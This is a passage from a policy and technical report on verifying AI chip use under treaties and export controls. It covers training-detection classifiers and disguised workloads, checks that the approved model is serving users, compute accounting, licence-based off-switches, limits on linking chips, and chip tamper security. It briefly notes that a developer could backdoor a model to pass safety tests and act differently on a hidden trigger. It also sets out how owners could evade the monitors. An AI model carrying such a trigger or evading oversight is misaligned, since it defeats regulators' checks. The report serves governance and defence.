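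Over five rounds, they then invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to catch them. A classifier trained only on undisguised workloads missed some disguises entirely. Once trained on other disguises as well, it caught new ones 92.2 per cent of the time on average. Detection fell as low as 43 per cent against an evader who had studied the inner workings of an earlier version of the classifier. Without that evader's disguises, the average was 95.2 per cent. Training spread over several GPUs was easier to catch, with detection rates of at least 99.6 per cent, because the traffic between chips gave further clues. The tests used at most eight GPUs, so they provide little direct evidence about clusters of thousands, though an evader would have more traffic to hide in a larger cluster.

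False alarms would still be a burden. The classifier mislabelled about 3 per cent of other work as training. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips serving users could have about 300 wrongly flagged at a time. A verifier could reduce the number by watching for longer before raising an alarm, or by using the classifier only to decide which chips to inspect.

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. Software under the owner's control currently collects them, so an owner could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for protected hardware that reads the sensors, signs the results and proves that nobody has replaced the classifier. The chip already produces a useful signal and mainly lacks a trustworthy way to report it, which is a strong practical argument for a built-in mechanism. Even with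 such hardware, the verifier would learn only that the chip was training something, not how large the run was.

### Checking which model answers users

To check compliance with a rule on safety tests, a verifier has to confirm that users are getting the model that passed. Giving the approved model the same question and comparing the answers is unreliable, because an honest provider would often fail this check. Computers round the results of fractional arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the chip, the software and how busy the server is. In one experiment, researchers gave a large model the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different outputs.

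*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes a check that tolerates rounding differences between the provider's computation and the verifier's. To choose its next token, a model gives every candidate a score, adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. A number called a seed determines the noise, so if the provider and the verifier use the same seed, they should nearly always choose the same token. When their tokens differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token scored below its own choice. Rounding usually causes small, rare gaps, while a different model or setting causes larger or more frequent ones.

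In tests of the method, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. From 300 tokens of output, it could detect almost perfectly whether a provider had quantized the model to 4 bits, storing the weights as much coarser numbers to save money. An entirely different model should normally be easier to detect. The smallest changes were harder to detect when the provider and verifier used different types of chip. The method requires no extra work from the provider. The verifier has to run the model, but it can process a finished answer in one pass, which is often three to five times as efficient as generating it.

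The shared seed is important because other methods compare only the model's internal calculations. A provider could write any text, run it through the approved model and submit the resulting calculations as evidence. The calculations would be consistent with the text even though the model had not generated it.

Mathematical proofs could in principle remove the need to re-run anything, but they are very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only randomly selected parts of the calculation, and covers models with up to 70 billion parameters. According to the paper, such a proof concerns a replay in a standard form and is not evidence that the original computation took place.

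The check in *DiFR* is the most practical of these for the safety-test rule. After users had received their answers, the verifier could pick some at random and re-run them with the approved model. It would need access to the weights and to users' prompts, presumably inside an enclave or a trusted cluster. It would also need some assurance that it was sampling from all the answers and not from a selection the provider had prepared.

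### Finding work that the owner left out

A certificate, a transcript or a re-run answer can confirm that an owner's statement about a declared job is true, but it cannot rule out an undeclared job. A developer might submit an accurate transcript of a permitted training run, then carry out a forbidden run on the same chips the following month. Shavit's random inspections can catch such a run because the firmware saves snapshots even when the job is undeclared. But the inspections cover only monitored chips, and a great many are needed if the limit is low.

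Baker and colleagues suggest that the chip could number its workload certificates and keep the count in memory that the owner cannot reset. If the count stood at 412 and the owner produced 411 certificates, the verifier would know that one was missing. This works only if the firmware that issues certificates is always running. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a check made outside the chip, in which the verifier records hashes of all traffic into and out of a data centre and the owner must later match that traffic to declared work.

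Compute accounting starts instead from the total that the chips could have done. The verifier counts the hours for which they were available, works out how many hours the declared jobs needed, and looks for a gap. For each job, Baker and colleagues use this formula, in which utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the job achieved:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

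A cluster of 10,000 H100s provides 87.6 million chip-hours a year. Suppose the owner declares 25 million for the training run from the earlier example and 60 million for serving users. The remaining 2.6 million may have been lost to repairs and idle time. But at 40 per cent utilisation they would also be enough for 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP of secret training, nearly four times the draft treaty's limit, so the owner would have to show that the chips were idle.

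The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent but the owner achieved 50 per cent, the declared training run took only 20 million of the 25 million hours. The owner could have used the other 5 million for hidden work, enough for 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If the verifier instead assumes 50 per cent, an honest owner who achieved only 40 per cent could account for just 20 million hours and would appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable rate for each type of job and helping honest owners to reach it, though rivals may be reluctant to share that kind of engineering advice.

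An owner could also inflate the declared work, for instance by claiming to have run the same job twice or by including pointless calculations. The verifier would have to look for duplicates and examine the code. Scientific work needs its own checks, but a verifier could re-run random pieces of a physics simulation from saved states, much as it would replay segments of training. Owners could also move scientific work to other kinds of chip, or disclose it if it isn't sensitive.

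The main difficulty is that a low limit requires precise accounting. At 40 per cent utilisation, a secret run of 10^24 FLOP takes 694,000 chip-hours, or 0.8 per cent of this cluster's total for the year. About 80 of the 10,000 chips could do it by running all year. The verifier would therefore have to account for more than 99 per cent of the hours, or more than 99.9 per cent for a cluster ten times as large. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, 92 per cent would be enough for the smaller cluster. Estimates of utilisation are far too inaccurate for the lower limit. A signed log from each chip would help a great deal, because the verifier could look for 80 chips with unexplained activity instead of a small discrepancy in a total.

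### When the rule misses the danger

Under premise 4, what the chip records must be relevant to the rule. A count of operations alone fails this test for any rule about training, because it can't distinguish 10^24 FLOP of training from 10^24 FLOP of weather forecasting. Shavit's snapshots and transcripts would pass if the problem of forged histories were solved, since they identify the model, the data and the length of the run. But even with accurate records and full compliance, a treaty could fail to prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues treat choosing the rules as a separate problem from verifying them.

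Limits on training computation are an indirect way to limit what models can do, and distillation weakens the link between the two. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so that the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities with much less computation. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the draft treaty's limit. If those tokens came from the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the small model would benefit from a training run 40 times as large as its own. The chip's count would still be correct, and the owner would have broken no rule.

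The treaty could count the large model's training too. A workload certificate might then show where the data came from, if the large model had also run on monitored chips. But if the developer had collected the data from a foreign company's chatbot, the chip would receive it as ordinary data.

Heavy computation at inference causes a similar problem. A developer can often get better results from a finished model by letting it reason at length or attempt a problem many times. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so with 10^24 FLOP the 400-billion-parameter model could produce 1.25 trillion tokens of reasoning. A limit on training does not cover this computation. Extending the limit to all computation would also prohibit ordinary commercial service, since 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days.

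Test scores are closer to the real concern, but they also have weaknesses. A developer could train a model to behave safely in tests but differently when it meets a hidden trigger. A small amount of further training can also change a model after it has passed. A hash of the weights would expose any such change, but the developer would then need a new test for every update. Shavit suggests that tests might include training the model further on a dangerous task to see what it could easily learn. He also proposes rules that would cap the score on chosen tests for any model that had received more than a certain amount of training in writing code. To enforce such a rule, the verifier would need the transcript as well as the operation count.

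Any fixed threshold will also become outdated. The computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so more models are passing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Better algorithms also let developers reach a given level of ability with less computation, so a dangerous model may eventually fit below the limit. Baker and colleagues conclude that no treaty could keep a particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification, with thresholds that the parties review regularly, as a way to oversee the most advanced models while governments prepare defences.

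## Licences, cluster limits and off-switches

In every mechanism described so far, the chip signs a statement about its firmware, location or work, and an inspector has to follow up if the statement is wrong or missing. A chip could also enforce a rule directly, by slowing down or stopping when it lacks permission to run. CNAS distinguishes "verification", in which a chip's user makes claims that another party can check, from "operating licenses", which it would use against owners who refuse to take part in a legally required check. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal to extend export controls on less secure chips, makes a similar division. It lists location checks and metering under oversight, and licences and limits on the links between chips under enforcement.

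### The same parts in reverse

Reporting and prevention need almost the same hardware. A licence reverses the two sides' roles in attestation. The chip supplies a random number or its own serial number, a regulator signs a message containing it, and the chip checks the signature with the regulator's public key. A counter can also serve either purpose, by counting up to give an inspector a total or counting down from an allowance to zero.

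Baker and colleagues describe a way to combine the two called compliance-locking. The chip signs certificates for its workloads, and the verifier issues the next licence only if the certificates show that the owner has followed the rules. The chip slows down if the licence does not arrive.

This overlap means that a state cannot easily accept one function and rule out the other. If a chip has a protected counter and firmware that the manufacturer can update, an update could turn a meter into a cut-off. A state that agreed only to reporting would want to know who could sign such an update.

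### How offline licensing works

The best-known preventive mechanism is offline licensing, which Kulp and co-authors at RAND, an American research organisation, described in 2024. According to O'Gara and colleagues, it has three components: a licence that grants an amount of computing, a meter that tracks how much the chip has used, and a throttle that limits the chip when the allowance runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that RAND's scheme reduces the chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would then have the capacity of 100 unthrottled ones, and the 104-day training run in the previous section's example would take more than 28 years.

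The licence is "offline" because the chip needs no internet connection. An owner can email a cluster's serial numbers to the regulator, receive the licences and copy them onto the machines.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file with an allowance, a licence number and the identity of one chip. The allowance is in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's example grants 10^15 of them, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The firmware then follows four steps:

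1. **Find a licence.** When the chip starts, the firmware looks for a stored licence and checks the regulator's signature. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher number than any licence the chip has already used.
2. **Stop if there is none.** Without a valid licence, the chip asks for one and does no other work.
3. **Load the allowance.** The firmware permanently records the licence number, so that the owner cannot use the licence again, and adds the allowance to the meter.
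4. **Count down.** The meter falls with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for the next licence.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track hours of use. The firmware can count them without working out what the chip is computing. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a chip could meter, including energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory. Metering several at once would make tampering harder, because the readings should agree with one another. The chip could also restrict just one function, such as memory transfers.

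The size of the allowance determines how quickly a regulator can stop a chip. If a new model turned out to be dangerous and the regulator stopped issuing licences, the chips would keep running until their existing licences ran out. With shorter licences, the chips would stop sooner, but Petrie thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of permanent memory for recording used licences. If each licence took one bit and the chip had 100 bits to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. Owners could also save up licences to prepare for a cut-off, so Petrie suggests that regulators require attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

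Intel On Demand already requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip, and RAND noted the resemblance to its own scheme. The product shows that a commercial processor can check a licence and change its behaviour accordingly, which supports premise 2, that an AI chip can run verification functions. It is weak evidence for premise 3, that the owner cannot defeat them. A state might gain a military advantage by unlocking its AI chips, so it could have a stronger motive to cheat than a customer avoiding Intel's fee. Intel's customers also agree to the arrangement when they buy, whereas under an AI agreement the regulator could disable the main function of a chip that the owner had already paid for.

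### Thousands of switches on one chip

The firmware version relies on a single check, so a successful physical attack on that check would unlock the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes repeating the check in thousands of "security blocks", small circuits spread across the chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or directing packets of data. To use the chip without permission, an owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

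When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero operations. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the owner passes to the authoriser, the body that issues licences. The authoriser signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, then raises its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops doing its part of the work, which makes the chip's results useless.

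Engineers call this a dead man's switch because it acts when a signal stops arriving. Petrie chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown location.

The random numbers also remove the need to store old licences. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block per day for five years, they would use about 3.65 × 10^13 licences. The chance that a new 128-bit number matched the number in any of those licences would be about 1 in 10^25.

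Petrie's figures bear out the earlier estimate that 10,000 such blocks would occupy less than 1 per cent of an H100. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate, that is 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share taken by 10,000 blocks is:

(10,000 × 40,000) / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005, or 0.5 per cent

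This estimate assumes that the blocks' transistors are as densely packed as the rest of the chip's, and it leaves out the circuits that carry random numbers and licences around the chip. Even if those circuits doubled the total, they and the blocks would together occupy only 1 per cent of the chip.

Petrie's estimate that each licence request would contain about 10 kilobytes of random numbers also appears too low for a chip of this design, since 10,000 numbers of 128 bits come to 160 kilobytes. The lower figure would fit a chip with fewer than 1,000 blocks. Any network can carry either amount. Petrie expects the objection to be about secrecy. A data centre cut off from the internet for security would have to send out regular messages, and its operators might worry that stolen data was hidden in them.

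The obstacles are mostly practical. Any new circuits have a lead time of several years, engineers would have to fit thousands of them into an already crowded layout, and a leading chip designer would have to agree to do it. A flaw in the circuits could also stop legitimate work, although chip makers already manage this risk for the many ready-made circuits they buy from other companies.

### Limits on linking chips

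A designer could limit how many chips work together instead of how long each one runs. In a "fixed set", also proposed by Kulp and co-authors, the manufacturer assigns each chip to a pod. Chips exchange data at full speed within their pod but slowly with anything outside it. The owner could still serve users or train small models, but a large training run would need many pods and would spend most of its time waiting for data.

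*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal, which began with a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, to keep traffic outside the pod below 1 gigabyte a second. This would severely slow ordinary training. In the simplest arrangement, each pod holds a copy of the model, and the pods exchange their proposed changes to it after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at four bytes each, the changes total 288 gigabytes. Sending them once over a 1-gigabyte-a-second link would take almost five minutes, while a whole step in a normal cluster takes about a second.

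O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, the adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and can communicate with only a limited number of other chips, whose identities it checks. Only a regulator or another trusted body can change the limit. One way to enforce the cap is to encrypt all traffic between chips and hand out only as many keys as the owner's permission allows. Blackwell servers already encrypt traffic between chips for confidential computing, so part of the hardware needed exists.

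Either version has to allow for repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of faulty GPUs or memory, according to figures quoted in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). Technicians need to swap broken chips, but a pod that accepts replacements might also accept extra chips. O'Gara and colleagues list a secure way to replace chips among their open questions.

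A more basic problem is that developers are learning to train over slow links. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run over ordinary internet connections. Each participant had at least eight B200 GPUs and trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps before exchanging anything. It then sent only the largest changes, heavily rounded, and kept the remainder to add to the next round. This made each message more than 146 times smaller, reducing the 288 gigabytes to about 2. A link carrying 1 gigabyte per second could send that in two seconds, although each participant also had to download the others' changes.

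The finished model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the new model was well behind the best models available when Lidin and colleagues published their result in March 2026. The training run was still the largest of its kind at that point.

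The table compares four such runs with the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft treaty, using the formula from the previous section (six operations per parameter per token):

| Run over the internet | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | Share of the draft treaty's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 6% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 29% |
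| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3% |

A run about twice the size of Covenant-72B would therefore reach the treaty's limit. Restricting chips to fixed sets of eight would not obviously prevent such a run, because each participant in Covenant-72B had roughly the hardware that one set would contain.

Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B in 2026. It is the smallest of the four but tested a different weakness. In Covenant-72B, every participant had to hold a complete copy of the model, so a small pod would limit the model's size. Pluralis-8B was divided into seven stages, and each machine held only one. Over 40 days, 330 machines contributed, joining and leaving freely. Most had consumer GPUs, which rules for data-centre chips would not cover. The system achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a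 conventional H100 cluster. If that ratio held for larger runs, slow links would force a cheater to use about 1.6 times as many chips.

Nobody has yet shown that these methods work for the largest models. The 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP run in the earlier example would use about 75 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did. A fixed set would probably still make such a run slower and more expensive, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no quantitative analysis of how slow the links would have to be to prevent leading-edge training while allowing legitimate scientific computing. O'Gara and colleagues expect training over slow links to weaken licensing much less than it weakens fixed sets, because every chip would still need its own licence.

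### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

A licence applies to everything a chip does. Blocking only forbidden work would restrict honest owners less, and Nvidia has tried this on a mass-market product. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, it introduced a gaming card that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed roughly in half, while games ran normally. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards for gamers and offered miners a separate product. Miners soon recovered part of the lost speed, and by May 2022 they could run the restricted cards at full speed.

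Limiting AI training would be harder than limiting Ethereum mining. Every Ethereum miner had to follow the same published procedure exactly, whereas a developer can write a training program in many ways and disguise it as something else. Nvidia's opponents were also profit-seeking miners with far fewer resources than a state. On the other hand, Nvidia was protecting sales to gamers, and it might have put more effort into security under a treaty.

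The episode is stronger evidence against selective blocking than against licensing. Petrie argues that licensing firmware would probably be simpler to write than the mining limiter, because it does not have to tell one workload from another. In 2024 he estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. A simpler check should contain fewer mistakes, but it could still be broken within the several years that an AI chip stays in use.

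### Whether anyone should be able to stop a chip

The case for prevention is that a penalty may come too late. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy within hours of finishing training. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run a month later, sanctions cannot undo it, though they may deter another. If the chips' licence expired during the run, training would stop before the model was complete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists remote deactivation as a method that parties to the treaty might use, so that its executive council could disable chips if it could not verify compliance.

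Prevention also helps with chips that the verifier cannot find. In the earlier example, if the 800 GPUs that never attest needed licences, they would stop working within days or weeks, wherever they were. Baker and colleagues point out that tamper-proof, compliance-locked chips would therefore deal with undeclared clusters, which workload certificates alone cannot do. This applies only to chips made with the mechanism, so the verifier would still have to track down older chips and any factory making chips without it.

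The case for these mechanisms is weaker in a known data centre, because inspectors can turn off the electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on link speed, four include kill switches and three include firmware licensing. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort at monitored sites, since the operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. They see licensing and similar methods mainly as ways to make a shutdown unnecessary and reduce inspectors' work.

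The first objection to prevention is that a false refusal stops the chip immediately, whereas a false report leads to an inquiry while the chip keeps working. In the earlier example of a data centre with 10,000 chips serving users, a compliance lock that acted automatically on Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could wrongly shut down about 300 of them.

Chips could also stop because the licences never arrived. Petrie recommends that licences last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection or send the files by satellite or courier. Longer licences make the system more tolerant of faults but delay an emergency stop. A regulator would have to decide in advance whether fault tolerance or a fast stop matters more.

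Sabotage could do more lasting damage. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licences, the chips that depended on them would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in different parts of the world and using separate keys for separate batches of chips. The backups make the keys harder to destroy, but each one is another copy that someone might steal and use to issue unlimited licences.

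*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the main objection to remote disablement as political. Whoever can withhold licences can threaten to do so over a trade dispute or a war, and the threat grows as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI. Many states would not accept a foreign government having that power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which raises the question of who should hold the keys.

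They also outline a design that gives the verifier "visibility but not veto power". The prover's chips need licences to run, but the prover issues the licences itself, using a small number of its own chips that the verifier knows about. The verifier monitors all communication with those chips and so learns of every licence. If a state had declared 10,000 chips and the verifier saw licences going to 10,800, it would know that 800 were undeclared, but it could not switch any of them off.

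This arrangement removes the verifier's direct means of coercion but still reveals hidden clusters. The prover could still fear sabotage of the chips that issue licences, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping spares in highly secure places, where the verifier can confirm that they exist. The arrangement also gives up the main benefit of prevention, because a state that openly broke the agreement could keep licensing its own chips. It seems best suited to a treaty whose parties want early warning of cheating and would respond by other means.

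Export control is different because the exporting government wants to be able to refuse permission. Foster, the congressman who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Newsroom America reports that it would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and a licence check before a chip could connect. Foster's plan would thus extend US law from reporting where chips are, the concern of the Chip Security Act, to preventing their unlicensed use.

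His outline does not specify what the chip would connect to or whether its licence would expire. A single check at installation could keep a smuggled GPU from starting work, but it would not stop one that its owner had installed legally and later moved or rented to a prohibited customer. Stopping that GPU would require a licence that expires and a regulator willing to refuse renewal.

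## Whether the chip's owner can defeat the mechanism

An expiring licence stops a GPU only if the owner cannot bypass the check, and a signed record helps an inspector only if the owner cannot forge it. Premise 3 is that the owner cannot defeat these functions unnoticed. This depends heavily on who the owner is and whether inspectors can examine the chip afterwards.

### Why holding the chip changes the problem

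Nvidia designed its security features for ordinary cloud computing, where the company running the machines has a reputation to protect and seldom has a reason to take chips apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a RAND report's finding that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

Under an AI agreement, the party with a motive to cheat would keep the chip in its own building for years. It could also practise on spare chips. Baker and colleagues use a price of about $30,000 for an H100, so a state could ruin a hundred while learning to defeat the mechanism and lose only $3 million. A treaty could make such practice harder to hide by requiring owners to hand over the remains of broken chips.

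A state can also recruit help. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all work with their government against the verifier. Ordinary computer security usually assumes that some of these parties are trustworthy. Many of the security experts they interviewed said this differed from the scenarios they normally plan for.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips

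A tamper-evident device retains signs of interference that an inspector can find, such as a broken seal. A tamper-proof device prevents interference or responds to it by disabling itself. No device can resist every attack, so "tamper-proof" is a matter of degree.

According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, tamper evidence is enough for verification, provided that nobody could secretly tamper with a large number of devices. A guarantee about future use, such as a licence, also needs a tamper response that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can bypass the check or extract the keys, because evidence found later cannot undo unlicensed use.

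Tamper-evident chips require frequent inspections, since a state could complete the 104-day training run in the earlier example between two annual visits. Inspectors need access to a random sample from a complete list of chips. They also need a way to tell deliberate tampering from ordinary repairs, and there could be many repairs because GPUs in large clusters often fail.

Tamper-proof chips need far fewer visits from inspectors, who mainly have to confirm at the start that the protection is genuine. The protection then works even if the owner moves the chip to a hidden data centre. But it is much harder to engineer, and a false alarm could destroy a working chip.

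Scher and Thiergart rate tamper-evident chips as highly feasible within one to five years, with options including seals, special packaging and video surveillance. They add that these measures only detect violators, so an agreement would also need a means of enforcement. CNAS recommends making chips tamper-evident first and working towards tamper-proofing in later generations.

Tamper evidence requires some of the inspections that advocates hoped to avoid by building verification into the chip. These visits would be less intrusive, because an inspector can check a seal without seeing the owner's models or code, and the chip keeps recording between visits. But a verifier cannot check seals in a state that refuses all visits to its data centres.

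### Firms, smugglers and states

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts adversaries into three tiers. A firm avoiding a fee or a reporting rule will mostly look for software weaknesses, and signed firmware with properly enforced secure boot can deal with most of those. A well-funded criminal network can also attack some chips physically with equipment anyone can buy. A state has specialised semiconductor laboratories. The paper proposes that cheating should cost firms and criminals more than compliance, and that interference by states should leave evidence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods aim to ensure for nuclear material.

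CNAS instead describes settings as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial, which reflects a difference in motive that the three tiers leave out. Evidence of tampering may deter an owner who needs to keep the tampering secret, but it won't deter one who doesn't mind being discovered.

Neither source rates every mechanism against every adversary, but their reasoning suggests roughly these levels of assurance:

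| Mechanism | Firm | Smuggling network | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware attestation | High, with current firmware | Moderate | Low; moderate with tamper-evident chips and inspections |
| Timed location check | High | Moderate, because each chip has its own key | Low for small numbers of chips |
| Signed record of computation | Moderate, since nobody has built a full version | Low, because the final user would not submit records | Low; moderate with tamper-evident chips and inspections |
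| Limit on links between chips | High | Moderate | Low, and training over slow links may avoid the limit |
| Licence check in firmware | High | Moderate, until someone finds a flaw common to all chips | Low |
| Licence checks in thousands of circuits | High | High, if the circuits share no flaw | Moderate at best, and untested |

These ratings depend heavily on how many chips an attacker needs. An attacker has to repeat a physical attack on every chip, whereas a flaw in the firmware affects every chip that runs it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it economically implausible for even a state to alter thousands of chips one by one. Under a treaty with a low limit, a state might not need thousands. About 80 H100s could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a year, and a state laboratory might well manage to alter that many. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, it would have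 to alter about 800.

Petrie's design tries to make even a single chip hard to defeat by giving it thousands of security blocks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough for the protections used in smartcards and payment terminals. The extra power and design effort that larger blocks need may be a bigger problem than the space, because even with four times as many transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would contain only 2 per cent as many transistors as an H100. Repeating the block also gives no protection against a mistake in its design, since every copy would contain the same mistake.

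### The security record

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and concluded that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust. One hardware security expert told them that researchers had broken every hardware security module (a component that does only security work) they had obtained. Researchers have also defeated secure boot on products from Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX, and some of those who broke leading companies' protections worked alone on small budgets.

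Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust features, according to Baker and colleagues. Intel (2026) has since published figures for the firmware behind these features over three years:

| Vulnerabilities, 2023–2025 | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential-computing firmware | 55 | 31 |
| Of which outsiders found | 19 | 5 |
| Root-of-trust firmware | 85 | 12 |
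| Of which outsiders found | 13 | 0 |

The total is 183, or about five a month. Intel competes with AMD, and such counts depend partly on how hard a company looks for flaws and how much it discloses. AMD's first full year of publishing the flaws it found itself was 2023. Companies can repair many firmware flaws with updates, so products with a long list of them are not necessarily still insecure, but the list suggests that a state with good researchers could expect to find more.

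These are features of central processors, but *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that a GPU's confidential mode depends on them. Less data is public for Nvidia. Bryant's *2024 Intel Product Security Report Released* reports 18 vulnerabilities in Nvidia's GPU category for 2024, all of high severity, but not how many affected the security components. Intel also cites a 2024 ABI Research comparison of chip companies' security practices, in which Nvidia scored 61.7 and Intel 82.2.

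Research since 2025 gives only limited reason to trust GPU confidential computing more. Unlike the H100, Blackwell chips encrypt their memory, but they still rely on CPUs, in which researchers keep finding flaws.

Discoveries of hardware flaws of all kinds have become more common. Design & Reuse's *How AI might trigger a hardware security emergency* reports that the US national vulnerability database listed 2 hardware flaws in 2015, 115 in 2020 and 566 in 2025. Part of the increase probably comes from closer attention after researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two serious groups of processor flaws, in 2018. AI may speed up the search further, which would help chip makers test designs before manufacture but would also help states look for flaws in chips they already own.

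The iPhone's record is more encouraging. Jailbreaking, which gets around the phone's secure boot, was common in the early to mid-2010s. Baker and colleagues quote an assessment that publicly known methods now work only on phones whose owners have not updated the operating system for several years. This is good evidence that a determined company can greatly improve the security of a mass-market device. But the assessment covers only public methods, and a state may have others.

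A discovery in June 2026 also qualified the improvement. *A new unpatchable flaw in Apple chips* (Belic, 2026) reports that a company selling hacking tools to government agencies had published a flaw in the permanent start-up code of iPhones from 2018 and 2019. Apple cannot repair the flaw with an update. The code had been in use for about seven years before the flaw became public, and an AI agreement might have to rely on a chip for nearly as long.

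### Why AI chips are hard to secure

Chip makers compete mainly on performance, which security can reduce, as Asad and Grunseid's tests of confidential mode showed. Fixing a flaw can also delay a product's release. One expert told Baker and colleagues that it is "very difficult" to persuade hardware companies to give up performance for security. Built-in verification makes this conflict worse because the same chip must do the AI work and check it. Strengthening the check may require the maker to delay or redesign a product worth billions of dollars.

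Complexity also makes a verification mechanism harder to secure. Intel attributes some of the difference between its root-of-trust figures and AMD's to its security processor having fewer jobs. Intel's processor mainly checks firmware at start-up, while AMD's has many other tasks. This explanation is favorable to Intel, but it fits the general experience that components with fewer functions are easier to secure. An AI chip is far more complicated than either processor, and a verification function that monitored the chip's main work would have to interact with much of the chip.

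Outsiders do little testing of hardware security. Intel's own researchers found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities that the company fixed in 2024. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* presents this as a success for internal testing, while Baker and colleagues cite it as a sign that hardware companies rarely engage leading outside experts. Both may be right, but a rival state has little reason to rely on a company's tests of its own product.

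When Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, Nvidia had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies with such programmes rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. A cluster of 10,000 H100s costs about $300 million, so someone who wanted to unlock one could offer far more for a flaw.

Flaws in circuits or read-only code last as long as the chip, and replacing millions of insecure chips would be extremely expensive. If cryptography built into the circuits became obsolete, perhaps because of quantum computers, the owner would also need new hardware.

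### Making the mechanism harder to defeat

Experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues often recommended putting security functions in a dedicated module, because a small component is easier to check and protect. The paper contrasts such modules with Nvidia's GPU System Processor but omits the H100's two security processors, which Gu and colleagues described. Outsiders know too little about those processors to judge whether they are as isolated as a dedicated module should be. Given the expert's remark about broken modules, a dedicated module would help but not fully solve the problem.

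The module CNAS proposes would block outdated firmware, so the chip's owner would have to install the manufacturer's fixes. Any software attack the manufacturer knew about would therefore stop working sooner.

More outside testing would cost relatively little. CNAS recommends adversarial testing, bug bounties and a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in today's AI chips. Testing should come before mass production, while the designer can still correct the circuits. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with pilot projects, then inviting leading experts to attack the design, and only then asking chip makers to adopt it. Open designs would attract more scrutiny. One interviewee described a hardware security laboratory that does about 90 per cent of its adversarial testing on open-source hardware, which is easier to study.

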